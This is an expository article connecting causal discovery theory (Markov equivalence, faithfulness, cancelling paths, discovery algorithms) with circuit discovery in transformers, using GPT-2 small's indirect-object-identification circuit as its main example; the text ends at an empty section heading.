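# Causal discovery, identifiability and the recovery of circuits from neural network computation graphs

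## Two searches for a causal graph

Causal discovery is the study of how to recover a causal structure from data. The structure is a graph with variables as nodes and causal effects as arrows, and the data may come from observation or experiments (*Causal discovery methods in psychological research*). Much of the field uses only observational data because the experiment that would settle a causal question is often difficult or impossible to carry out (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019, *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*).

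Circuit discovery is part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a neural network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. It is also a search for a causal graph, but anyone with a copy of the trained network can already list its parts and which parts feed into which others. Researchers still need a short account of the few parts, among thousands of connections, that produce one particular behaviour.

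The two fields share a vocabulary because interpretability borrowed methods from causal inference. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces the spread of these methods in interpretability to a 2020 paper by Jesse Vig and colleagues. Vig's team scored the parts of a language model with effect measures that Judea Pearl, a founder of modern causal inference, had developed for causal models in general.

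### Causal graphs

A directed acyclic graph (DAG) is a finite set of nodes with arrows between them, such that following the arrows never leads from a node back to itself. The nodes with arrows pointing into a node are its parents, and every node that the arrows lead to from it is a descendant. A structural causal model adds one equation per variable,

$$V_j = f_j(\mathrm{Pa}(V_j), \varepsilon_j),$$

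where $\mathrm{Pa}(V_j)$ stands for the parents of $V_j$ and the noise term $\varepsilon_j$ for every influence that the model leaves out. Causal discovery usually assumes that the noise terms are independent of one another, which rules out a hidden common cause of two variables in the graph.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates such equations, without noise, by means of a gas grill:

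- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

With the gas connected, the knob at 3 (high), the igniter pressed and meat on the grill, the equations give a gas level of 3, a flame of 3 and meat cooked to 3 (well done).

A graph of this kind can force conditional independences on the data. Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if, once Z is known, learning X does not change the probabilities of Y: $P(Y \mid X, Z) = P(Y \mid Z)$. A test called d-separation uses only the graph to find the independences it forces. The test examines the paths between two variables, where a path may run with or against the arrows, and three patterns that can occur along them.

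In a chain, A → B → C, A affects C only through B, so conditioning on B blocks the path between them. For example, the gas level affects the meat only through the flame, so among grills with equal flames, the gas level gives no further information about the meat.

In a fork, A ← B → C, B is a common cause of A and C. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) uses the example of a job-training programme. Motivated people are more likely to enrol, and more likely to find work whether or not they enrol. Even if the programme is useless, its graduates will find work more often than other people, but the difference will vanish when equally motivated people are compared. So conditioning on B blocks the fork too.

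A collider, A → B ← C, reverses the rule by blocking the path between A and C until someone conditions on B or one of its descendants. FlowingData's *fake correlation* (2015) gives an example from the sociologist Gabriel Rossman. Among people who hope to work in Hollywood, acting ability and good looks are unrelated, and both help a person get cast. Being cast is therefore a collider, and anyone who looks only at actors with parts has conditioned on it. A bad actor who got a part is probably good-looking, so the two qualities become negatively correlated among working actors, although neither affects the other. Having won an acting award is a descendant of being cast, so conditioning on it also unblocks the path.

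A set of variables **Z** blocks a path if the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in **Z**, or a collider that is not in **Z** and has no descendants in **Z**. If **Z** blocks every path between X and Y, then **Z** d-separates them, and X and Y are independent given **Z** in every distribution the model can generate. The converse, that every independence in the data comes from a d-separation in the graph, is a further assumption called causal faithfulness.

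### Interventions and identifiability

An intervention sets a variable from outside. It replaces that variable's equation with a constant, leaves the other equations unchanged, and deletes the arrows into the variable from the graph. Pearl writes this as $\mathrm{do}(A = a)$. If somebody pours kerosene into the grill and lights a low flame with a match, Flame becomes 1 and Meat cooked becomes 1, while Gas level stays at 3. The change affects only the descendants of Flame, so an experiment can reveal the direction of an arrow when a correlation cannot.

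Observing a value and setting it are different operations, and the job-training example shows by how much. Write L for motivation, A for enrolment and Y for employment. The observed distribution factorises as

$$P(L, A, Y) = P(L)\,P(A \mid L)\,P(Y \mid A, L),$$

and under the intervention the middle factor drops out:

$$P_{\mathrm{do}(A=a)}(L, Y) = P(L)\,P(Y \mid A = a, L).$$

Motivation is now distributed as it is in the whole population. It is distributed differently among people who enrolled by choice, so their employment rate combines the effect of the programme with the effect of being the kind of person who signs up.

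Identifiability is the problem of whether data can answer a causal question. *Do-calculus enables estimation of causal effects in partially observed biomolecular pathways* gives the standard definition, in which an effect is identifiable if all models that fit the assumed graph and give the same distribution of the observed variables also give the same effect. Similarly, when the graph is unknown, it is identifiable if no other graph meets the stated assumptions and produces the same data.

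In *A Discovery Algorithm for Directed Cyclic Graphs*, Richardson (1996) asks what a researcher could infer about a causal graph from an oracle that correctly answers every question about conditional independence. The oracle removes the problems of small samples and noisy measurements, but the researcher often still cannot infer the whole graph. For example, the oracle gives the same answers for the chain A → B → C and the fork A ← B → C.

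### A transformer as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score, called a logit, for each token that could come next. At every position in the text it maintains a vector called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each layer adds to the stream in two steps. First, each attention head reads the stream at the current position and the earlier ones, gives each of those positions a weight, and adds information from the positions with the largest weights to the current position. Then an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which is a small feed-forward network, reads each position separately and adds its result. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits.

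Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, write one layer as follows, leaving out biases and normalisation:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_{h} \Delta_h^{(i)}(x_i) + \Delta_{\mathrm{mlp}}^{(i)}(x_i^{\mathrm{mid}}).$$

Here $x_i$ is the stream on entry to layer $i$, each $\Delta$ is what one component adds, and $x_i^{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the stream after the heads have added their part. Since nothing ever overwrites the stream, the recursion unrolls into a plain sum:

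$$x_{\mathrm{final}} = x_0 + \sum_i \sum_h \Delta_h^{(i)}(x_i) + \sum_i \Delta_{\mathrm{mlp}}^{(i)}(x_i^{\mathrm{mid}}).$$

The $x_i$ inside each term is itself a sum of the same kind, cut off at layer $i$. These sums determine the computation graph, in which a function that takes $a + b$ as input receives one edge from $a$ and another from $b$. A head therefore receives an edge from the input and from every head and MLP in earlier layers. An MLP receives all of these and also an edge from each head in its own layer, and the output node receives an edge from every other node. Heads in the same layer have no edges between them because they run in parallel.

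GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. By these rules its graph has 158 nodes (144 heads, 12 MLPs, the input and the output) and 11,611 edges. Each head uses its input in three separate ways, to compute queries, keys and values. Matches between queries and keys determine which positions the head attends to, and the values determine what it copies from them. Counting these three uses as separate inputs gives 32,491 edges.

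Mueller and colleagues treat this graph as the full causal graph by which the network turns an input into an output. It is an unusual structural causal model because the network's weights specify all the equations and there is no noise, so the prompt determines every other variable. An arrow also means less here than in the grill example, where it means that one variable affects another in at least some circumstances. An arrow from an early head to a late one means only that the early head's output is a term in the sum that the late head takes as input. That output may not affect what the late head computes.

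### Indirect object identification

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) was the first large attempt to find which of these arrows matter for a piece of ordinary language use. In its task, indirect object identification (IOI), the model completes sentences with two names in them. One begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right continuation is Mary, the indirect object, rather than John, the subject. Three steps are enough to get the answer: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

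Wang and colleagues measure success by the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the subject's name. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 and favours the correct name 99.3% of the time. This percentage overstates how well the model does the task, because the model may rank a third word above both names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% when the model has to produce the correct name itself.

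GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards and the task is narrow, but both are still heavily used, partly for convenience. Chen and colleagues, for example, ran their main experiments on GPT-2 because it was the only model that all the earlier discovery methods supported.

### Ablation

Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the computation graph that is responsible for some behaviour. To test whether a candidate is responsible, they have to run it without the rest of the network. But every component's input is a sum, and the terms from the removed components must be replaced. Ablation replaces a component's real output with a substitute, and ablation methods differ in the substitute they use.

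Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zero, which is simple but arbitrary, since later components may rely on that component's average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with it and switched to mean ablation, which uses the component's average output over a reference set of prompts. The average removes information that varies across the set and keeps information that is constant, so the choice of set matters a great deal. Their set uses the IOI sentence templates with three unrelated names, so that no name occurs twice. Averaging over ordinary IOI prompts would have kept the information that one of the names is a duplicate, which is part of what the model needs for the task.

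Resampling ablation replaces the component's output with its output on a different prompt. The substitute is at least a value the component produces in normal operation, whereas zero or an average may be unlike any input the later layers received in training.

### Activation patching

Activation patching, one of the main experimental tools of circuit research, is resampling ablation with a deliberately chosen second prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The researcher chooses two prompts that differ in one respect, runs the model on the first and saves its activations, then runs it on the second while overwriting one activation with the saved value, and observes how the output changes. The researcher repeats the patched run for every component of interest.

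Patching can find only components whose outputs differ between the two prompts. If the second prompt replaces all the names with unrelated ones, patching can find every component relevant to IOI. If it only swaps the roles of Mary and John, a component that signals "some name has occurred twice" has the same output on both prompts, so patching it has no effect.

Patching can run in two directions. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted prompt into a run on the clean one, to test whether the clean value is necessary to keep the behaviour. Denoising copies from clean to corrupted, to test whether the clean value is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show that the two tests are not symmetric. If a component C needs correct signals from both A and B, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone does not restore it, because B is still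 corrupted. If C needs a correct signal from only one of them, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising A alone leaves it intact, because B still supplies a correct signal. An experimenter who patches in only one direction will therefore miss components in one of the two cases.

After a patch, everything downstream recomputes, so the experiment measures a total effect. Mueller and colleagues write it for a component $z$, an input $x$ and an output measure $m$ as

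$$m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z = z_2)),$$

where $z_1$ is the component's natural value and $z_2$ the substitute. They call this an indirect effect, because from the standpoint of the input it is the influence that passes through $z$. The do-operator is the one from causal inference, and for once nobody has to worry about whether the intervention was clean. Overwriting a number in a computer's memory changes that number and touches none of the other equations.

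### Path patching

A total effect does not reveal the route. A head might act on the output directly, or only by way of a later head, and the two cases can look identical under ordinary patching. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced for IOI, isolates one connection, from a sender head $h$ to a receiver $r$. It takes four runs of the model:

1. Run the original prompt and save all activations.
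2. Run the new prompt, with its three unrelated names, and save those as well.
3. Run the original prompt again with $h$ set to its value from the new prompt and every other head frozen at its original value. Record what $r$ would now receive.
4. Run the original prompt once more, give $r$ the recorded value, let everything after it respond, and measure the logit difference.

The other heads are frozen in the third run, so $h$ cannot influence $r$ through them. It can still influence $r$ through MLPs, which are recomputed. A "direct" path in this work therefore means one with no other attention head on it. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2023) later extended the method to any number of paths at once.

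### The heads in the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first path-patched every head's connection to the logits, and only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero) sharply reduced the logit difference. These name mover heads attend from the end of the sentence to the indirect object, with an average weight of 0.59, and copy the name they attend to. To check the copying, Wang and colleagues computed what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for these heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

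Patching two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, raised the logit difference. These negative name mover heads attend to names as the name mover heads do, but lower the logits of those names, so in normal operation they make the correct answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that they may make the model's predictions less confident, since a confident mistake produces a high loss in training.

Path patching into the name movers' queries then revealed four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), which make the name movers favour Mary by lowering their attention to the subject, John. The S-inhibition heads depend on duplicate token heads and induction heads, which detect that John has occurred before, and the induction heads depend on previous token heads.

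The researchers found the last type of head by accident. To check that they had missed no copies, they knocked out all three name movers together, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. A second round of path patching showed that other heads, which had contributed little while the name movers were intact, had taken over the name movers' function. Wang and colleagues kept the eight whose effect exceeded 2%, a cut-off they call arbitrary, and named them backup name mover heads. The finished circuit has 26 heads of seven types. With everything else mean-ablated, it reaches 87% of the full model's logit difference, a measure of its circuit faithfulness, which is unrelated to causal faithfulness.

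### The known graph and the unknown one

A researcher in causal discovery tries to infer an unknown graph from data about some variables, and can rarely, if ever, intervene on them. Someone looking for a circuit in a neural network already has the graph that causal discovery would look for, along with every equation in it, and can set any component to any value as often as computing resources allow.

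Yet the IOI circuit depended on the choice of ablation, reference prompts and cut-off, and knocking out one group of heads revealed another. The search was for part of a known graph, whereas the theorems of causal discovery give the conditions under which data single out one whole graph among many. The field also has precise results on when observation cannot distinguish between graphs and when effects cancel and leave no trace. The question is which theorems still hold when the graph is given and only the part is unknown, and whether these problems have counterparts inside a transformer.

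## Markov equivalence: graphs that observation cannot tell apart

Two causal graphs over the same variables are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences, that is, if they have the same d-separations. The chain and the fork of the previous section are an example. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, instead call two graphs equivalent if, for any choice of parameters in one, some choice in the other gives the same distribution, and vice versa. *Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program* (2026) explains that the two definitions coincide if the equations can take any form. More data therefore cannot separate equivalent graphs, because both can generate the same distributions.

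### Three variables

Suppose that X affects Z and Z affects Y. The chain X → Z → Y gives the factorisation

$$P(X, Z, Y) = P(X)\,P(Z \mid X)\,P(Y \mid Z).$$

The first two factors multiply to $P(X, Z)$, which also equals $P(Z)\,P(X \mid Z)$. Substituting this gives

$$P(X, Z, Y) = P(Z)\,P(X \mid Z)\,P(Y \mid Z),$$

which is the factorisation for the fork X ← Z → Y. Rewriting $P(Z)\,P(Y \mid Z)$ as $P(Y)\,P(Z \mid Y)$ then gives the reversed chain, X ← Z ← Y. Anyone who has estimated the parameters of one of these graphs can calculate the parameters of the other two. All three graphs imply that X and Y are independent given Z, and they imply no other independence.

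The collider X → Z ← Y has the factorisation $P(X)\,P(Y)\,P(Z \mid X, Y)$. X and Y are independent but become dependent when we condition on Z. The other three graphs have the opposite pattern, so we can distinguish the collider from them by observation.

### The Verma and Pearl criterion

The skeleton of a graph is the graph without its arrowheads. A collider is unshielded if the two nodes with arrows into it are not adjacent (many papers call this a v-structure or an immorality). According to Verma and Pearl, two DAGs are Markov equivalent exactly when they have the same skeleton and the same unshielded colliders.

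The independences determine the skeleton because two nodes are adjacent exactly when no conditioning set separates them. No set can block a direct arrow, and if two nodes are not adjacent, conditioning on the parents of both always separates them.

The independences determine the unshielded colliders in a similar way. Suppose C is adjacent to both A and B, but A and B are not adjacent. Then some set separates A from B. If C is a collider between them, no separating set contains C, since conditioning on C would open the path. If C is the middle of a chain or a fork, every separating set contains it. When A and B are adjacent, no set separates them, which is why the theorem is restricted to unshielded colliders. The other half of the theorem, that the adjacencies and unshielded colliders determine all the independences, needs an induction showing that every open path in one graph has an open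 counterpart in the other.

The criterion makes it easy to sort all 25 DAGs on three labelled nodes:

| Edges | Graphs | Classes | Graphs in each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 3 in three classes, 1 in the other three |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 11 | |

With two edges, any of the three nodes can be in the middle, and for each choice there are four ways to draw the arrowheads. Three of these give a chain or a fork and form one class, and the fourth gives a collider, which is the only graph in its class. With three edges, there are eight ways to draw the arrowheads. Two of these make a cycle, and the other six have no unshielded collider, so they are all equivalent. Observation can uniquely identify only four of the 25 graphs, the empty graph and the three colliders.

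### One graph for a whole class

A completed partially directed acyclic graph, or CPDAG, represents a Markov equivalence class as one graph. It has the skeleton that all members of the class share. An edge is directed if it points the same way in every member, and undirected otherwise. The CPDAG for the class that contains the chain and the fork is X − Z − Y. *Improving Finite Sample Performance of Causal Discovery by Exploiting Temporal Structure* (2024) illustrates this with the same three graphs. Some ways of directing the undirected edges produce a graph outside the class. X − Z − Y can be directed in four ways, and the one with both arrows pointing into Z belongs to a different class.

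Some arrows in a CPDAG are not part of any unshielded collider. Suppose the graph contains A → C ← B and an edge between C and D, with D adjacent to neither A nor B. An arrow from D to C would create a new unshielded collider, A → C ← D, so the edge must run from C to D in every graph in the equivalence class. Other arrows can be forced because the opposite direction would create a cycle.

Graphs in the same class can imply different effects for the same intervention. In the chain X → Z → Y, intervening on X changes Y, but in the fork X ← Z → Y it does not. Causal discovery assumes that exactly one graph in the class produced the data. The undirected edges of the CPDAG are those whose direction in that graph cannot be determined from observation, and an experiment on the right variable can rule out some of the candidates.

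### What the algorithms return

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, follows the logic of the criterion closely:

1. Start with an undirected edge between every pair of variables. For each pair, look for a conditioning set that makes the two independent, trying the empty set first, then single variables, then larger sets. When one turns up, delete the edge and record the set.
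2. For every A − C − B in which A and B are not adjacent, make C a collider if the set recorded for A and B does not contain C.
3. Add any arrowheads needed to avoid a new unshielded collider or a cycle.

On data from the chain, the algorithm deletes the edge between X and Y and records {Z} as the set that separates them. Because Z is in that set, it is not a collider, and the algorithm returns X − Z − Y. On data from the collider, the recorded set is empty, so the algorithm returns X → Z ← Y.

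Greedy equivalence search (GES) gives each graph a score and moves from class to class in search of the highest one. Nazaret and Blei (2025), in *Extremely Greedy Equivalence Search*, describe its usual score, the Bayesian information criterion:

$$S(G; D) = \log p_{\hat\theta}(D; G) - \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,|\hat\theta|\,\log n.$$

The first term measures how well graph $G$ fits the data $D$ with its best parameters $\hat\theta$. The second is a penalty that grows with the number of parameters and the sample size $n$, and $\alpha$ (1 in the original version) sets its strength. GES starts from the empty graph, repeatedly adds the edge that raises the score most until no addition helps, and then removes edges in the same way.

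With unlimited data, both algorithms return the class of the true graph if causal faithfulness holds and there are no hidden common causes. GES also needs a suitable score, such as this one for linear models with Gaussian noise. But when Nazaret and Blei ran GES on simulated data with 10,000 samples, it often returned the wrong class, especially when the true graph had many edges. The true graph consistently scored higher than the one GES found, so the errors came from the search, which had added too many edges and got stuck.

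### How large the classes are

*Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models* (Gillispie and Perlman, 2013) counts the equivalence classes by computer for graphs of up to ten nodes. The ten-node case alone took nearly 2,253 hours of processor time. Ten nodes allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ DAGs, which fall into about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ classes. The average class has 3.73 members, and 27.5% of classes have only one. The largest class consists of the graphs in which every pair of nodes is adjacent, and has $n!$ members, or 3,628,800 for ten nodes.

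Schmid and Sly (2022), in *On the number and size of Markov equivalence classes*, proved that if every DAG on $n$ nodes is equally likely, the expected size of a DAG's class stays below a fixed bound however large $n$ becomes. A fixed share of DAGs, about one in 13.65 according to simulations, are the only members of their classes.

These averages are less reassuring than they look, because most DAGs are dense and researchers usually expect real causal graphs to be sparse. Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025), in *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*, studied sparse random graphs. They include each possible arrow with probability $p = C/n$, for a constant $C$ of at least 6, and reject any graph with a cycle. With a probability that approaches 1 as $n$ grows, the class then has at least

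$$2^{\,c\,n/\log^2 n}$$

members for some positive constant $c$, which is almost exponential growth.

Their proof uses David Chickering's earlier result that reversing an arrow v → w gives an equivalent graph exactly when v and w have the same parents, apart from v itself. This holds, for instance, if v has no parents and w's only parent is v. A sparse graph contains many such pairs with no node in common, and the arrow in each pair can be reversed without affecting the others. Twenty pairs give $2^{20}$ equivalent graphs, more than a million. If there are hidden common causes, equivalent graphs may differ even in which variables are adjacent.

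### Using the shape of the noise

Conditional independences are only one feature of a distribution, and assumptions about the equations can bring in others. Suppose that the truth is $Y = X + N$, where X and the noise N are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. A regression in the wrong direction gives

$$X = \tfrac{1}{2}Y + \tilde N, \qquad \tilde N = \tfrac{1}{2}(X - N),$$

and the new noise term $\tilde N$ is uncorrelated with Y. If X and N are Gaussian, then $\tilde N$ is also independent of Y, so the reversed model is just as good as the true one.

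Now let X and N be coin flips with values +1 and −1. When Y is 2 or −2, $\tilde N$ must be 0, and when Y is 0, $\tilde N$ is either 1 or −1. Y and $\tilde N$ are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent, so the reversed model violates the assumption of independent noise. In *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models*, Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2013) give the general rule that, for two variables with a linear effect, the reversed model works only if the cause and the noise are both Gaussian.

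Shimizu and colleagues extended this in 2006 to any number of variables with LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model). With the coefficients in a matrix $B$, the model is $X = BX + N$, which rearranges to $X = (I - B)^{-1}N$. Independent component analysis recovers the mixing matrix $(I - B)^{-1}$ except for the order and scale of its columns. The absence of cycles then settles the order, which gives the whole graph with all its coefficients. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) shows that this still holds if one of the noise terms is Gaussian. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) finds that the chain and the fork no longer produce the same distributions in this model.

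Nonlinear relationships can also reveal causal direction. Peters and colleagues show that the full graph of an additive noise model, $X_j = f_j(\mathrm{Pa}(X_j)) + N_j$, is usually identifiable. For two variables with a Gaussian cause and Gaussian noise, the direction stays ambiguous only if the function is linear. Linear Gaussian models, a standard choice in applied work, are thus an exception. Even they become identifiable if all the noise terms have the same variance, but this assumption depends on the units of measurement. Recording one variable in centimetres rather than metres multiplies its noise variance by 10,000.

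### Known order

Researchers often know something about the order of the variables, for example because some were measured years before others. In *Do we become wiser with time?*, Bang and Didelez (2023) analyse knowledge that sorts variables into tiers, with no arrow running from a later tier to an earlier one. In their seven-variable example, the CPDAG has arrowheads on two of its seven edges. Sorting the variables into three tiers raises the number of directed edges to six. Two of the four new directions follow directly from the tiers, and the other two from the rule against new unshielded colliders.

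Knowing the complete order of the variables removes the ambiguity. *Complexity analysis of Bayesian learning of high-dimensional DAG models* (Zhou and Chang, 2021) proves this using the fact that Markov equivalent graphs have the same skeleton. If two such graphs also share an order, every edge must point from the earlier node to the later one in both, so the graphs are identical. With three variables in the order X, Z, Y, only eight of the 25 graphs remain possible, one for each subset of the three possible edges, and each belongs to a different equivalence class.

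The remaining task is to decide which edges exist. Shojaie and Chen (2024) treat this as a variable selection problem in *Learning Directed Acyclic Graphs From Partial Orderings*. In the simplest version, the researcher regresses each variable on all the variables before it, then draws an arrow to it from each earlier variable that still helps to predict it when the other earlier variables are known. Any order yields some graph that fits the distribution, as *A polynomial-time algorithm for learning nonparametric causal graphs* (2020) points out, but only a correct order is sure to yield the true graph.

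Knowing the tiers is not enough for this simple method to work. Suppose a first-tier variable X affects Y₁, which affects Y₂, and both Y variables are in the second tier. Shojaie and Chen show that regressing Y₂ on the first tier produces a false arrow from X to Y₂, because the regression leaves out Y₁. Including all the other second-tier variables can also produce false arrows, since some of them may be colliders. Both errors disappear if there are no edges within the second tier.

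Even when the complete order of the variables is known, the data may not determine the graph if some variables depend exactly on others. If X and Z always have the same value and Y depends on that value, then either one alone predicts Y as well as both together, so we cannot tell from the data whether the arrow into Y comes from X or from Z. *A polynomial-time algorithm for learning nonparametric causal graphs* excludes such cases with a condition called the intersection property. This condition may not hold in a transformer, because its components have no noise of their own to prevent exact dependences.

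The order is known in a transformer because every edge runs from an earlier step of the computation to a later one. Any two subgraphs of the computation graph therefore share an order, and by Zhou and Chang's argument two different subgraphs cannot be Markov equivalent. Markov equivalence therefore cannot explain cases where two different circuits account equally well for the same behaviour.

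## The faithfulness assumption and how cancelling paths break it

Under the causal Markov condition, each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. Equivalently, every d-separation in the graph produces an independence in the data. Causal faithfulness is the converse assumption that every independence in the data corresponds to a d-separation in the graph.

Any structural causal model with independent noise terms satisfies the Markov condition, but it may violate faithfulness, which depends on the sizes of the effects as well as on the arrows.

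### A cancellation worked through

Suppose that X affects Y along two paths, one direct and one through Z:

$$Z = 2X + N_Z, \qquad Y = 3Z - 6X + N_Y,$$

where X and the two noise terms are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Raising X by one unit raises Z by 2, which raises Y by 6. The direct path lowers Y by 6. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$Y = 3(2X + N_Z) - 6X + N_Y = 3N_Z + N_Y.$$

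X has dropped out, so X and Y are independent even though two causal paths run from one to the other.

The other two pairs are dependent, with correlations of 0.89 between X and Z and 0.42 between Z and Y, and both stay dependent given the third variable. X and Y become strongly dependent given Z, with a partial correlation of −0.94. The true graph, in which all three variables are adjacent, implies no independences. The collider X → Z ← Y implies exactly the one independence found in the data, between X and Y.

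PC therefore deletes the edge between X and Y, records the empty set and makes Z a collider. GES scores graphs by their fit, but the wrong graph fits perfectly. If Y has variance 10, N′ has variance 0.1, and X, Y and N′ are independent, then

$$Z = 2X + 0.3Y + N'$$

produces the same joint distribution as the true model with one coefficient fewer, so it gets the higher score. More data will not help.

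The collider is the only graph in its Markov equivalence class, so neither algorithm leaves an edge undirected to warn of the error. A researcher who trusted the result would expect an intervention on Z to have no effect on Y, but raising Z by one unit raises Y by 3. The wrong graph does correctly predict that setting X has no effect on the distribution of Y.

If the noise were non-Gaussian, N′ would not be independent of Y, and LiNGAM could still find the true graph.

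### The measure-zero argument

If α is the effect of X on Z, β is the effect of Z on Y, and γ is the direct effect of X on Y, the paths cancel exactly when αβ = −γ. The points that satisfy this equation form a surface with no volume in the three-dimensional space of coefficients. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines proved more generally that, in linear models, the parameter values that produce an extra vanishing partial correlation have measure zero. They concluded that researchers can safely ignore such cases.

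Weinberger (2017), in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*, compares this to throwing an infinitely thin dart to hit a particular line on the board. Geometry alone does not make a hit improbable, since the thrower might be aiming at the line. So the argument also needs an assumption about how coefficients get their values. Weinberger takes a sufficient assumption from the philosopher Daniel Steel, that each coefficient varies continuously even when the others are fixed.

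### Near-cancellation in finite data

Changing the −6 in the example to −5.9 makes the distribution faithful, but the correlation between X and Y is then only 0.03. In a sample of 1,000, two unrelated variables will often show a correlation that large by chance, so PC will usually delete the edge and return the same wrong graph.

A larger sample would fix this case, but the same problem would return if the coefficient were even closer to −6. James Robins and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Under faithfulness, PC is pointwise consistent, meaning that for any one distribution its chance of error goes to zero as the sample grows. It is not uniformly consistent, because no sample size keeps the chance of error low for all faithful distributions at once.

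Zhang and Spirtes (2003), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, restored the uniform guarantee with a stronger assumption. A Gaussian distribution is λ-strong-faithful to a graph if

$$|\rho(X_i, X_j \mid X_S)| > \lambda$$

whenever the set S does not d-separate $X_i$ from $X_j$. Here ρ is the partial correlation and λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0 this is ordinary faithfulness.

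The measure-zero argument does not carry over to this assumption. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference*, calculated how much of the coefficient space violates it, for linear models with noise of variance 1 and coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Three mutually adjacent variables already give six surfaces on which faithfulness fails. Three of them are simply α = 0, β = 0 and γ = 0. The others are

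$$\gamma + \alpha\beta = 0, \qquad \beta(1 + \alpha^2) + \alpha\gamma = 0, \qquad \alpha - \beta\gamma = 0.$$

On the first surface, the two paths from X to Y cancel. On the second, the effect of Z on Y cancels the correlation that their common cause X creates. On the third, X and Z look independent given Y, because conditioning on the collider Y creates a dependence that offsets the effect of X on Z.

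Strong faithfulness turns every surface into a slab whose thickness depends on λ, and the slabs do have volume. Uhler and colleagues proved lower bounds of the form $1 - (1-\lambda)^m$ on the share of the space they fill, where the exponent m depends on the graph. For ten nodes the bounds work out as follows:

| Graph on ten nodes | m | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, with all arrows pointing away from the root | 9 | 61% | 8.6% | 0.9% |
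| Single ring (ignoring arrowheads) | 46 | 99% | 37% | 4.5% |
| Eight parallel two-step paths from one node to another | 1,032 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 64% |

In a graph with $p$ nodes, $m$ is $p - 1$ for the tree and grows roughly as $p^2/2$ for the ring. For parallel paths it is $(p-2)(2^{p-3}+1)$, which more than doubles with each added node.

The share of violations was similarly high in simulations with random graphs. With ten nodes and an average of only two neighbours per node, it was nearly 100% for λ = 0.1, about 90% for λ = 0.01 and about 70% for λ = 0.001. The share rose with the number of nodes and the density of the graph.

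Some of these violations come only from weak arrows. A tree has only one path between any two nodes, so nothing can cancel, and a correlation is small only if some coefficient on the path is small. When Uhler and colleagues repeated the simulations without coefficients near zero, violations became much rarer in trees. They hardly changed in the graphs with parallel paths, because large effects can cancel as well as small ones.

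The percentages also depend on the coefficients being uniformly distributed. All the surfaces pass through the origin, so a distribution with more weight near zero would produce more violations, and one with more weight near −1 and 1 would produce fewer.

### Nonlinear models and neural methods

Newer discovery algorithms use neural networks to fit the relationships between variables. In *Since Faithfulness Fails*, Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) tested whether these algorithms run into the same limit. They generated data from random graphs, using small, randomly initialised networks as the equations. For each dataset, they estimated λ as the threshold on partial rank correlations that best separated the d-separated cases from the rest. With six variables and an average of one neighbour each, only about half of the distributions were strong-faithful at λ = 0.03, and 20% at λ = 0.1.

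They then built an idealised method for five-node graphs, which trained a separate network for every variable with every possible set of parents and used the results to score every possible DAG. Scoring every DAG removed search errors, and the networks could represent the true equations because they had the same architecture as those that generated the data. Even so, the method found the right equivalence class for only 26 of 90 datasets with 250 samples, 34 with 2,500 and 35 with 8,000. The estimated λ was around 0.2 for the datasets it solved with 20 samples and always below 0.05 for those that needed 8,000.

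Four published methods (DCDI, BayesDAG, DiBS and SDCD) also did poorly. On graphs with ten nodes, their average F1 scores were between 0.52 and 0.61, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of reported edges that are correct with the share of true edges found. More data did not reliably help. DiBS, for example, stopped improving after about 800 samples.

Across 90 ten-node distributions with 8,000 samples each, the rank correlation between estimated λ and the methods' average error was −0.46. The link is clear, but it leaves most of the variation in error unexplained. Olko and colleagues did not vary λ alone, so other features of the difficult datasets may have contributed.

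### Systems that cancel on purpose

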